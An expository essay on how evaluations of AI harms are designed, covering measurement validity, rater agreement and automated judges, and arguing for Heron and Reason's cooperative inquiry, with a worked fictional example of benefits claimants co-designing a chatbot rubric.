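# Cooperative inquiry and the measurement of AI harms: affected people as co-researchers

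## How evaluations of AI harms are built and who decides what they measure

A model evaluation is a planned test that researchers run to support a claim about how an AI model behaves. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of prompts, a rule for scoring the answers, and a final figure for comparing models. Developers often publish these figures in a "system card" when they release a model. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that policymakers and users rely on these published results instead of running their own tests.

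Some evaluations test whether a model can do something, such as solve a maths problem or help with a cyberattack, and others test whether it does harm. Tests of harm are harder to build because people are more likely to disagree about whether a sentence is demeaning than about the answer to a sum. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), test conditions also differ from real use to varying degrees, so benchmarks of either kind can miss risks that arise in new settings.

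### Harm to one user and harm to a community

Some harms fall on one person and can be traced to a specific conversation, as when a teenager tells a chatbot about self-injury and gets a careless reply. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ChatGPT gives American teenagers an inadequately empathetic or understanding reply in roughly 100,000 such conversations a month. The estimate multiplies a test result by several assumed figures, including how often teenagers use these tools.

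Other harms affect people as members of a group. In the taxonomy of *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), *stereotyping* means that a system's outputs reflect fixed beliefs about a group's members, as when a model writes about women doctors as if doctors were normally men. *Erasure* means that a group, or something associated with it, is systematically missing. For example, a woman planning to marry her female partner searched for "lesbian wedding" and kept getting pictures of straight weddings. Another harm is worse service, which *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes as a system optimised for one group performing poorly for others. A speech recogniser that mishears one accent more than another is an example.

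In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) uses biased facial recognition to distinguish individual, collective and societal harm. A person of colour who is treated unfairly because of the system suffers an individual harm, and the harm to all such people together is collective. Everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and Smuha calls damage to that interest societal harm.

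A community can also lose something even when no single output is objectionable. For *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) asked applications built on language models questions such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and collected 280 answers. No answer named a city in Central, Western or Eastern Africa. Southern Europe came up in almost half of them, and London was the only Northern European city recommended. Someone who likes museums would have no reason to complain about being sent to Rome, so the pattern appears only when somebody decides to compare the answers and count them by region. The choice of cities was itself a compromise. Qadri and colleagues used them as a stand-in for cultures because countries record ethnicity in different ways, if they record it at all.

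People in the same community can disagree about what counts as harm. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) warns that group-level measures assume members of a group experience harm in similar ways, and that letting a group's dominant members define harm can itself cause harm.

### From a vague idea to a score

Social scientists have for decades measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) applied this measurement procedure to AI evaluation, adapting a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

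Measurement starts from a *background concept*, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word. Researchers narrow this to a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition that sets boundaries and ties the word to things one can observe. They then build a *measurement instrument* to turn the definition into scores, using, for example, prompts, a scoring guide (or rubric), and raters who apply the guide. Applying the instrument to a model's outputs yields the *measurements*. Researchers are supposed to check their work at every step and revise the definition if they find a problem.

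Wallach and colleagues trace one harm, text that demeans social groups, from concept to score. The background concept covers every social group and every way of demeaning one, so the researchers first pick some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then pick a definition, such as text with dehumanizing or offensive associations. That definition is still too loose to count, so they look in linguistics and social psychology for patterns of wording that signal it, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They count how often each pattern appears and add the counts to get a score. An answer that twice compared older workers to worn-out machines and once called them a disease would score three.

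Next, someone has to do the counting. Linguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups know from experience how such words affect people, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) probably cost least but may need more training. All of them need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples. Finally, the researchers draw a sample of the model's outputs and score it. If the sample contains only answers to questions about office work, the result applies only to answers of that kind.

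The checks are checks of validity, that is, of how far a measurement reflects the concept it is supposed to measure. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds, and Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, who held workshops on the definition of erasure, work with three:

- *Face validity* is the extent to which a definition or an instrument looks reasonable.
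- *Content validity* is the extent to which the definition captures the most important aspects of the background concept, and the instrument in turn follows the definition.
- *Consequential validity* concerns what happens in the world as a result of measuring this thing in this way.

In the running example, a disabled reader might object that the list of patterns omits a familiar one, calling disabled people "inspirational". This omission is a failure of content validity, and until someone adds the pattern, an answer that praises a wheelchair user as inspiring for going to work scores zero. A problem of consequential validity arises if a company uses the scores to filter out demeaning text and the filter then blocks a disabled user who wants help writing about insults she has received.

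Some harms can't be measured with a list of phrases. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that existing definitions of erasure were often either too broad to use for measurement or tied to one setting, and they set out six things that a usable definition must specify. In the travel example, the researcher must say what is missing (African cities) and where she looked for it (the recommendations). She must say what knowledge the answers ought to reflect, describe a better set of answers for comparison, and explain how the actual answers play down what is missing. She must also name the unjust pattern that the better answers would do less to repeat, which here is the old habit in Western media of presenting Africa as a place of economic problems and seldom of culture. Naming that pattern is a moral judgment, and in Liu and colleagues' scheme the practitioner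 makes it.

### Agreement between raters, human and automated

When people do the scoring, researchers usually report inter-rater agreement: how often the raters give the same item the same label. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who labelled at random would still coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters label the same 100 answers:

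| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: harmful** | 10 | 10 |
| **Rater A: harmless** | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 answers, so p_o is 0.80. Each of them labelled 20 answers "harmful". By chance, both would say "harmful" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would say "harmless" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance and one means perfect agreement, so their 80% agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

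Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with more than two raters, missing labels and graded scales, and for these labels it is 0.38. The choice of correction can change the result considerably. The Brennan–Prediger version of kappa, which assumes that chance spreads labels evenly over the categories, would give 0.60 for the same table.

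A high kappa means that the raters read their instructions the same way. Two raters using the list without "inspirational" could agree perfectly and both miss the harm. A low kappa may mean that the guidelines are muddled or that the raters see different harms in the same text. Yu and colleagues argue that systematic disagreement about harm between demographic groups is informative because it shows whose values the test reflects.

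Because human raters are slow and developers want tests they can rerun on every new version of a model, many evaluators use an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs against a rubric. These judges have their own biases. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge trained mostly on Western images may misjudge pictures of non-Western food or dress. *SHARP* (2026), a test of social harm, uses three commercial language models as judges, and its scores hold only for that choice of judges, some of which were also among the models tested. When Yu and colleagues compared an automated judge with an expert on 30 replies to troubled teenagers, the two gave the same score 77% of the time, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. Their scores differed mainly when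 the expert saw a meaning beneath the explicit wording, which is worrying because people often demean others by implication.

### How well existing tests define what they measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The benchmarks' authors had defined what they were measuring in 78.2% of cases. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, "harmlessness" being one example, which leaves about four benchmarks in ten with a definition that is widely agreed. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to. (The reviewers had some trouble agreeing too: on 46 papers that two of them read, the Brennan–Prediger kappa averaged 0.524.)

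Most of those benchmarks test abilities, but safety benchmarks are no better founded. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 38% tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Pass-or-fail rates were the main or only result in 79%, which counts a mild insult the same as an incitement to violence. Just 36 graded harms by severity, and the designers of only 14 gave a principled reason for the grades. And 81% tested only for risks that their designers had specified beforehand, so they would miss harms the designers had never encountered.

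In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers, in a search that ended in early 2024. They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model or its training data, to a harm that users later experienced.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used tests of stereotyping. According to Wallach and colleagues, the designers of both went straight from a general description of a stereotype to a test that relied on crowdworkers, without defining the term precisely. They had not settled whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so each crowdworker had to decide.

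### Who makes the choices

When companies test their own AI systems, it is mostly their own staff who choose the harm, the groups, the definition, the raters and the score at which to worry. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to test for harms such as stereotyping and erasure, most of them at large companies or AI startups. Public tests seldom fitted their products, and most of the interviewees had built their own tests from company data. Several gave low priority to measuring a harm if they could see no clear way to fix it. That is reasonable for a team with limited time, but it is a poor way to find out which harms matter most to the people who suffer them.

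Commercial pressure also discourages developers from evaluating social impacts. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, for how much detail they gave on social impacts. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, since the researchers found outside studies by searching for these topics. Their interviews are stronger evidence. One person at a for-profit developer said that bias was "not a priority right now", citing the political climate, and that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

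The people affected by a system's outputs or decisions, whether or not they use the system, have little part in building its evaluations. Johnson and colleagues observe that participants typically come in at the end, to rate outputs. By then others have fixed the definition and the rubric, and a rater who thinks the rubric misses the point has nowhere to record that. Wallach and colleagues see a chance for people to take part earlier, because once the definition is separate from the instrument, anyone can argue about what "demeaning" should cover without knowing any machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues would concentrate participation on the definition, arguing that full participation at every stage does not scale well.

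Cooperative inquiry, a research method that John Heron and Peter Reason developed, gives the people a study concerns a much larger role. They share in every decision, from the first question to the published report. Would evaluations specify and measure harms to communities better if affected people worked on them this way? Could those people stay independent of the company that builds the model and pays for the test?

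## Cooperative inquiry as Heron and Reason set it out

John Heron (1928–2022) founded the Human Potential Research Project at the University of Surrey in November 1970, partly to develop what he called person-centred research methods. Early the next year he presented a paper, "Experience and method", to the British Psychological Society. In *My Early Engagement with Humanistic Psychology*, Heron (2012) recalled arguing that original researchers have to direct their own thinking and action, so a central question for psychology is how people develop this capacity. He argued that only someone who is developing it can answer the question properly, so the researcher has to be both experimenter and subject. Heron thought that people develop this capacity most fully in equal relationships, so pairs or groups could do such research together. The paper also discussed *consensus collusion*, a group's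 unspoken agreement not to notice what would upset its shared view.

Heron also argued, as Reason (2022) recalls in *Celebrating a Great Life*, that everyone has a political right to help produce knowledge about themselves. Peter Reason met Heron in 1978, shortly after returning from the United States with a doctorate, and the two joined a London discussion group on new ways of doing research. The group led to a 1981 book, *Human Inquiry*, which Reason edited with John Rowan. The psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote in a review that it deserved to be burned, while Carl Rogers, a founder of humanistic psychology, called it a "gold mine". Heron and Reason then decided that they had theorised enough and needed to develop a practice. In 1982 they began an inquiry with 16 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) who wanted to practise holistic medicine.

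Cooperative inquiry is research done with people rather than on them. In *The Practice of Co-operative Inquiry*, Heron and Reason have everyone do both the thinking and the acting, which most research on people divides between researchers and subjects. As *co-researchers*, the members of a group share in decisions about the question, the method, the interpretation and the report. As *co-subjects*, they act and record what happens to them. When a community panel approves a questionnaire for other people to fill in, the two roles are split, because the panel members are at most co-researchers and the volunteers who fill it in are only co-subjects.

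*Research with People* (Reason and Heron, 1986) gives two arguments for the rule. The first is that people's intentions and choices are among the causes of what they do. A researcher who decides everything her subjects do removes those causes and is no longer studying persons in the full sense, so the subjects have to help plan the study. The second is that when a researcher draws conclusions about an experience she has never had, without consulting those who have, the findings directly reflect neither her experience nor theirs.

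The first argument supports only part of the rule. An anthropologist who watches people go about their lives also leaves their choices intact, even if she then analyses her notes alone. The case for sharing the interpretation and the report therefore has to rest on the second argument and the argument from political rights.

### Four ways of knowing

Research reports consist mostly of statements, and Heron thought that statements were only one kind of knowledge. He began with three kinds and in 1992 added a fourth, the presentational:

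- *Experiential knowing* comes from direct encounter with a person, place or thing. Much of it is hard to put into words.
- *Presentational knowing* gives an experience its first form, in a story, a drawing, a movement or an image.
- *Propositional knowing* is knowledge about something, in statements and theories.
- *Practical knowing* is knowing how to do something, and people show it by doing it.

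A nurse visiting a new mother at home might sit in the kitchen and feel that something is wrong, which is experiential knowing. When she later tells a colleague about the closed curtains and the unopened post, her story is presentational knowing. Her conclusion that the mother may be depressed is propositional knowing. If she can raise the subject without frightening the mother away, she also has practical knowing.

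Heron and Reason claim that knowledge is more valid when the four kinds of knowing agree. This is sensible enough, since a mismatch is a sign of error. If the nurse believes that mothers resent direct questions, but the mothers she asks seem relieved, she has misjudged either mothers in general or these ones. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because the same person supplies all four, and someone with a firm prejudice may have impressions, stories, theories and habits that fit together. Reason and Heron accept that their procedures do not make knowledge valid in any absolute sense, but they say the procedures can make plain the perspective that a finding comes from.

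This kind of validity is also different from validity in measurement, because a group might know a harm thoroughly in all four ways and still write a poor rubric for it.

Heron and Reason think practical knowing completes the other three kinds of knowing. In *A Participatory Inquiry Paradigm* (1997), they give it primary value, in the service of human flourishing. In their later chapter on practice, they make the testable claim that a group that sets out to change something will describe it more richly than a group that sets out only to describe it. This is plausible, since the nurse will not find out how a mother answers a difficult question until she asks it. But Heron and Reason base the claim on experience and philosophical reflection, and cite no comparison between the two kinds of group.

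Heron and Reason allow for both informative and transformative inquiries. An *informative* inquiry aims mainly to describe or explain something, and it mainly produces statements, stories or images. A *transformative* inquiry aims at change, and its main products are the members' new skills and the changes they have made, with any written report secondary. A project to define and measure a harm would be mostly informative, which is the purpose Heron and Reason rated lower.

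### The four phases in the health visitors' inquiry

Heron and Reason illustrate the four phases with an inquiry that Hilary Traylen set up as a research student at the University of Bath. Traylen invited colleagues in south-west England to look into the sources of stress in their work as health visitors, the British term for nurses who call on families with young children. Reason and Heron (1995) record in *Co-operative Inquiry* that eight health visitors worked together for nine months, meeting for an afternoon about every three weeks.

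In the first phase a group agrees on its focus, forms questions or propositions, and plans how to explore them in practice and record what happens. The health visitors at first resisted the idea that they could be researchers. They then traced much of their stress to what they called "hidden agendas". They often suspected depression, child abuse or drug-taking in a family but did not raise it, partly because they doubted they had the skill to deal with the answer.

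The second phase is action. Members do what they agreed to do, and observe and record the results, while staying open to finding that practice does not support their original ideas. The health visitors first talked about how they felt and how they were handling their suspicions at the time. They then picked out families at risk, rehearsed difficult conversations in role play, and agreed to raise their concerns with the families directly.

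Heron and Reason call the third phase the touchstone of the method. By now the members are so deep in what they are doing that they may see it afresh, go off in an unplanned direction, or forget that they are part of an inquiry. The health visitors found this phase terrifying and liberating. They felt that they were really doing their job at last, but they worried about what they would uncover. Traylen was anxious too and had disturbing dreams. The members had to stay in close touch to support one another.

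In the fourth phase the group meets again, shares what happened, and reconsiders its original ideas, which it may revise or throw out. It then plans another round and can change its methods as well as its question. The health visitors went through several such *inquiry cycles*. Reason (1994), in *Co-operative Inquiry, Participatory Action Research & Action Inquiry*, lists three results: the health visitors changed their own practice, they wrote a report in their own language for colleagues and managers, and Traylen wrote her dissertation.

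Traylen wrote that the members grew more confident and assertive, especially where they felt others were manipulating or undervaluing them. These results all concern the health visitors and reflect their own view of the inquiry. In their retelling, Heron and Reason don't report how the families fared or whether any child was safer.

The families were on the receiving end of every new approach the group tried, but they were not members of it. This is an example of a more general problem. Heron and Reason say that a group loses valuable information if it ignores what such outsiders could tell it, but breaks a norm of cooperative inquiry if it collects that information without giving them a say in how the group explains and uses it. The most thorough remedy is to bring some of the outsiders, or their representatives, into the group. Otherwise the group can hold a series of small joint inquiries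 with them, or help them start their own group.

Heron and Reason recommended inquiries in which professionals and the people they serve, such as doctors and patients, study their relationship together. As of 2001, they had not heard of a full inquiry of this kind, but they expected that somebody would do one sooner or later. An inquiry by AI developers and people affected by their models would be an example.

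### Size and length

In 1995 Reason and Heron recommended groups of six to eight people. Smaller groups have too little variety of experience, and larger ones need a more careful and skilled facilitator. An experienced facilitator might manage twelve people, or eighteen to twenty with a partner. In groups larger than that, professional staff end up making most of the decisions about how the group works, and the result is no longer, strictly speaking, cooperative inquiry.

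A full inquiry often takes six to ten cycles. These can fit into a short workshop if the members are studying something they can do in the room, such as meditation. If they need to try things out at work, the cycles may take a year or more. The 16 GPs completed six cycles, meeting for a long weekend after every six weeks in their surgeries. Even on a brisk schedule, an inquiry takes far more of people's time than a focus group does.

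Practitioners disagree about how strictly to follow the scheme. Lesley Treleaven, who ran an inquiry with women at an Australian university, thought formal cycles would constrain the group and began with an open space in which the women told their stories. McArdle (2004), in *Does method exist?*, a chapter of a thesis on her own inquiry group, encourages readers to treat method as a set of ideas. Reason and Heron agree that real inquiries are untidier than the model, with small cycles inside large ones, but they keep the repetition because most of their case for the findings depends on it.

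### How a group checks itself

Heron and Reason accept that people can fool themselves about their own experience, and they worry about two mechanisms in particular. In *unaware projection*, looking hard at something one cares about stirs up anxiety, which distorts what one sees. In *consensus collusion*, a whole group protects itself through the same distortion. The GPs, for example, had spent half a lifetime becoming orthodox doctors, so they had good reason not to notice evidence that they should practise differently.

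Heron and Reason want a group to practise *critical subjectivity*. Its members keep their personal experience as the basis of what they know, but they examine it and state the perspective they are speaking from. Heron and Reason set out procedures meant to help members do this.

Repeated cycling is the main one. An idea that looks convincing after one round has to hold up through several more, and members can correct it each time. Groups *diverge* when members pursue different aspects of the topic and so see more of it, and *converge* when everyone returns to the same aspect to check it in more detail. For two cycles the GPs each followed their own interests: some organised self-help groups for patients, and others closely examined their own lives. At the third meeting they formed two subgroups, one to work on sharing power with patients and the other on spiritual interventions.

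Heron and Reason also call for what they term authentic collaboration. Members must make the method their own, and over time each should speak, be heard and influence decisions as much as anyone else. In the GPs' group, vocal cliques sometimes dominated the discussion and the men were more outspoken than the women. Reason and Heron concluded that the group had achieved authentic participation only "to a modest degree".

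Heron and Reason recommend a devil's advocate to guard against consensus collusion. Any member may formally take on the role at any time to challenge the group's assumptions or point out that it seems to be suppressing something. Because it is a role, the critic need not believe the criticism, and nobody has to take it personally. Reason and Heron found it useful to give the advocate an object to hold as a symbol of the role. A group of youth workers made the practice routine. Whenever someone presented what they had learned, one small group asked questions on the assumption that it was wrong, confused or dishonest, and another supported the presenter.

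Groups also need a way to manage distress, since upset or frightened people tend to steer an inquiry away from whatever is upsetting them. Heron and Reason used co-counselling, in which two people take turns listening while the other works through a feeling. They also advise groups to balance action with reflection and to tolerate confusion without trying to resolve it too early.

Reason and Heron say that the procedures counteract the threats without eliminating them, and their examples bear that out. Traylen noticed that her group tended to collude in getting on with the action when it should have been reflecting. The doctors' inquiry included a review against the procedures after every cycle, but its members still colluded to ignore their fear of radically changing how they practised. Reason and Heron name that collusion as a source of distortion. That somebody noticed these problems is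 a point in the procedures' favour, but nobody compared these groups with others that didn't use the procedures.

### Unequal influence and the right to write

Most inquiries begin with one or two people who know the method and recruit the rest. Heron and Reason write that there can be "no absolute parity of influence" between initiators and recruits, and that it is a mistake to try for it. They doubt that any group has fully achieved parity, even over five to eight cycles. But the initiators can gradually shift from strong influence to a role more like that of consultants to their peers. They can get this wrong by holding on to control too tightly or by giving it up too soon.

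In the doctors' inquiry, Heron and Reason at first reviewed by themselves how well the group had applied the validity procedures at the end of each cycle. By the fourth meeting, the whole group was doing the review. Heron seems to have found it hard to give up control. Reason recalls often saying, in the later years of their work together, that Heron was dedicated to collaborative approaches "so long as you collaborate in his way".

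Since parity is out of reach, the method needs a minimum standard. Reason says that full consensus on every decision would be ideal but is rarely practical, so everyone must at least learn how the inquiry works and give free and informed assent to all decisions about its process and outcome. A group can therefore be unequal and still cooperative, but not if its members can only comment on decisions that others have made.

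Groups also have to decide how to write the report, and few write it together, because not everyone has the interest or the skill. Under Heron and Reason's rule, any member may write whatever they like about the inquiry, provided they state who the author is and whether the other members have seen, approved, edited or contributed to the text. For example, a note might state that all members approved the report, or that its author alone is responsible. The rule protects dissenters, because a majority can withhold its approval but can't stop a member from publishing. However, it applies only to relations within the group, not to an outside funder who holds the data or wants to read the draft first.

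### Objections to the method

The most obvious objection is that people are poor judges of their own experience, which is why science tries to use detached observers. Heron and Reason answer that people can learn to look at themselves critically, and that a detached observer lacks the experience being studied. This answer works better for some questions than for others. A disabled woman can say how it feels when a chatbot calls her inspiring for going to work, but she is no better placed than anyone else to say how often it happens to other people.

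A group may also make worse decisions than its members would make alone. *Participation* (Cooke and Kothari, 2001) brought together critics of participatory projects in developing countries, who argued that such projects can lead to an unjust exercise of power while promising the opposite. Some contributors were concerned that a show of consensus can hide or even deepen local inequalities. Bill Cooke's own chapter drew on social psychology, including research on *groupthink*, in which members suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, and the *Abilene paradox*, in which a group agrees to something its members privately don't want. Jerry Harvey named the paradox after a family trip that nobody had wanted to take. *Group Communication & Decision-Making*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a team whose members all dislike its new name but adopt it because each thinks the others are pleased.

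Heron and Reason can reply that they had been writing about consensus collusion for decades and had built a defence against it, the devil's advocate. This should work rather well in the Abilene case, where people already have doubts and the devil's advocate has permission to voice them. It is much less useful when nobody has doubts. A group of doctors may share an assumption so completely that none of them thinks to question it, and then they need an outsider. Heron and Reason did invite outside speakers to challenge the group at several of the doctors' meetings, but they treat this as optional. It should probably be required for a group that wants others to believe its findings.

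Critics also object that the groups are small and self-selected. Heron and Reason advise initiators to invite only people to whom the method appeals, which must leave out many who are busy, sceptical or shy. Reason and Heron wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a critic complains that they can work only with very small samples. They reply that they want to work "with people, not with samples", and that research is often useless in practice because nobody involved is committed to the question. This is a fair defence of learning by doing, but it does not help anyone who needs to know how common a harm is, because that estimate depends on how the sample is drawn.

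The same dialogue offers a partial solution. Reason and Heron would accept a questionnaire or even a controlled experiment, so long as everyone involved in the inquiry shared in designing it and interpreting the results. The method therefore allows numbers, and a group could in principle build a benchmark. But if eight people design a questionnaire and a thousand strangers answer it, the strangers are in the same position as the health visitors' families. A group that wants evidence from many people has to relax the rule of shared design and interpretation for most of them.

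Reason and Heron think that whether a group's findings hold elsewhere is the wrong question, because in their view nobody can generalise knowledge beyond the person or group that holds it. A group can only tell others what it found and suggest that they try it too. This seems too modest, since a report to managers and colleagues is useful to them only if some of it is likely to be true of their work. The natural way to find out is to have other groups repeat the inquiry. Reason and Heron considered a federation of groups, each exploring part of a large question, but had not managed to set one up by 1995. Participatory Methods' *The role of dialogue in Cooperative Inquiry*, which summarises a 2021 handbook chapter, still lists scaling up as a challenge and proposes parallel groups.

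Reason thought that cooperative inquiry was more likely to succeed with people who already felt relatively empowered, such as doctors, teachers and managers. He thought disempowered people could use it too, but might depend more on a facilitator at first. Later experience is more encouraging. In the Teso region of Uganda, women, young people, elderly people, disabled people and people with HIV formed one group, although at first they did not trust each other. They learned to collect stories of discrimination from others in their communities, met several times to discuss them, and presented their findings to local officials at public meetings, with a theatre group's help. Participatory Methods also describes eight American activists, most of them people of colour, who met six times over fourteen months and wrote a manifesto.

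Nearly all the evidence about the method comes from people who practise it, and Reason says he writes as an advocate. Practitioners' reports are good evidence that groups can work this way and that members value it, but weak evidence that such groups reach truer conclusions than a competent researcher working alone would.

### Methods with similar names and aims

*Participatory action research* is the approach closest to cooperative inquiry. It developed largely among poor and oppressed communities in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and starts from the idea that elites keep power partly by controlling what counts as knowledge. An organiser from outside often begins with something practical, such as a literacy class. In one Indian village, the class became a forum on the villagers' economic position, and they decided to build a road. Reason thinks this approach suits larger numbers of people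 who start with little power, and that cooperative inquiry suits small groups who want to improve something they do. He writes that, from the perspective of participatory action research, cooperative inquiry overrates psychology and neglects politics. The criticism in return is that participatory action research romanticises ordinary people and is "long on ideology and short on systematic practice".

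*Participatory design* involves future users in designing a product or computer system. It has roots in Scandinavian projects of the 1970s in which trade unions helped shape workplace technology. It aims at a system that works for its users, so a design team can succeed without producing a finding. Heeks, in *The Tyranny of Participation in Information Systems*, complains that developers have come to treat participation as a "magic bullet".

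Allison Druin, a computer scientist then at the University of Maryland, introduced a different *cooperative inquiry* in 1999. It is a form of participatory design in which children and adults design technology together, and it shares only its name and a general spirit with Heron and Reason's method. The children are partners in sketching and building prototypes, but they do not run repeated cycles of research into their own experience, and nobody expects them to decide what goes into a paper. In writing on computing, the phrase often refers to Druin's method, so a study described as "cooperative inquiry" may have nothing to do with Heron.

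### Five checks

Because the label is unreliable, it is better to look at what a study did. Heron and Reason require members to share in "all research decisions - about both content and method". Their four phases and their rule on reports show what the main decisions are, which gives five checks that anyone can apply to a study, whatever its label. The right-hand column applies them to a test for text that demeans social groups.

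| Did affected people share in… | Source in the method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. setting the question? | Phase 1: the group agrees on its focus | They help decide that the test should cover demeaning text, and which groups it should include |
| 2. choosing the measures? | Phase 1: the group agrees what to record and how | They help write the definition and the rubric, and add "inspirational" to the list of patterns |
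| 3. repeated cycles of use and reflection? | Phases 2 to 4, several times over | They use the model, compare notes, revise the rubric and try again |
| 4. interpreting the results? | Phase 4: the group makes sense of what happened | They help decide whether a gap between two models' scores matters |
| 5. deciding what to publish? | The rule on reports | They help decide what the report includes, and can publish a dissent |

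A study passes a check only if affected people helped make the decision. Consultation, where they give their views but others decide, does not count. They must give free and informed assent, but they need not have equal influence, since Heron and Reason doubt that any group has had it. A study in which affected people only rate outputs against a finished rubric therefore passes none of the five checks.

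The checks record who decided what, and a group that passed all five could still collude and produce a bad measure. The result also depends on who is counted as affected. The health visitors chose their focus, went through several cycles, interpreted what happened and wrote their own report, so their inquiry does well if the question is about stress among health visitors. But if the question is what happens to a family when a health visitor voices a suspicion of child abuse, the families are the affected people, and they had no part in any of those decisions.

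## The case for and against designing an evaluation this way

A fictional example with invented figures shows what cooperative inquiry would change in practice. A benefits office wants an advice chatbot on its website and must choose between two language models, X and Y. Ten people who claim benefits agree to test the models with a measurement specialist and a welfare-rights adviser, who helps people claim what the law allows.

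The specialist does not claim benefits, so she cannot fully be a co-subject. Heron and Reason allow researchers who start an inquiry from outside to take part as far as their own lives overlap with the topic. In the doctors' inquiry, the two of them tried out holistic methods in their own psychotherapy practices. The specialist could similarly ask the chatbot about her own taxes.

### From diaries to a rubric

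Measurement proceeds in sequence from a loose idea to a definition, an instrument and finally scores, while a cooperative inquiry repeats a cycle of phases. The simplest way to combine them is to complete the cycle at least once for each step of the measurement. Reason and Heron also link each phase of the cycle to one main way of knowing, which helps show what the claimants would be doing.

| Phase | Main way of knowing | Cycle that produces the definition | Cycle that produces the instrument |
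|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Propositional | Agree on a question, such as "How could this chatbot leave us worse off?", and on a diary form | Write prompts and a rubric that follow the definition |
| 2. Action | Practical | Put their own questions to both models for three weeks and save the answers | Score the same 50 answers separately, as a trial run |
| 3. Immersion | Experiential | Notice what an answer does to them when the rent is due | Notice answers that feel wrong but pass the rubric |
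| 4. Review | Propositional, starting from stories (presentational) | Tell one another what happened and draft a definition of the harm | Compare scores, revise the rubric and plan another trial |

At the first meeting, the claimants expect the chatbot to be rude because officials have been rude to them, so they list "insults" as the harm to look for. One member, who looks after her mother, asks model X whether she should apply for a carer's payment. X replies kindly that it is probably not worth the trouble because she works part time. She writes in her diary that she felt relieved, since she hates the forms. When she describes this at the review, another member says that he works the same hours and gets the payment.

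The group now has a second harm, which nobody had listed: advice to give up money that a person is entitled to. The claimants define it as any answer that would lead someone who followed it not to claim, or to stop claiming, money the law allows them. They then argue about whether an answer counts if it only fails to mention a payment, or if it correctly warns that a new claim could trigger a review of an old one. The trial run raises more questions. For example, four members mark down an answer that says "only you can decide whether it's worth the stress", and six let it pass, so the group has to write a rule about discouragement. Once the rubric gives consistent results, the group scores a large sample of answers from both models and interprets the figures.

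In the action phase, a claimant may follow bad advice and lose money. The group can agree that nobody acts on an answer until the welfare-rights adviser has checked it. This makes the test a little less realistic, because people read advice differently when they are about to rely on it, but the precaution is clearly worth it.

Some knowledge will also be lost in writing the rubric. A man who has dealt with benefits offices for twenty years may sense that an answer is putting him off before he can say which words do it, but the rubric contains only what he could put into words. An automated judge then scores thousands of answers using only the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people review an instrument's results and pick out the answers it wrongly flagged or wrongly passed. They think cases where the instrument's result was uncertain would be especially useful. The claimants could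 check a sample of the judge's scores in this way.

### A ranking that changes

The full run gives these results:

| Share of answers containing | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| an insult | 1% | 4% |
| advice to give up money one is entitled to | 20% | 8% |

An evaluator who had tested only for insults would recommend X. To combine the two harms in one score, the group has to decide how much each one counts. Let w be the weight on bad advice, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w the weight on insults. A lower score is safer:

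Score of X = 1 × (1 − w) + 20 × w = 1 + 19w

Score of Y = 4 × (1 − w) + 8 × w = 4 + 4w

The scores are equal when 1 + 19w = 4 + 4w, which gives w = 1/5. If bad advice has a tenth of the weight, X scores 2.9 and Y scores 4.4, so X looks safer. With equal weights, X scores 10.5 and Y scores 6, so Y looks safer.

The same result is easier to judge without the formula. In every hundred answers, Y gives three more insults and twelve fewer pieces of bad advice than X. Y is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks an insult is less than four times as bad as being talked out of money. Most claimants would probably think so, but that is a value judgment, and neither the specialist nor the adviser has special authority to make it.

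The changed ranking shows that the claimants' measure differs from the old one, not that it is better. The ranking might also have changed if the group had added a trivial fault, such as long-windedness, and given it enough weight.

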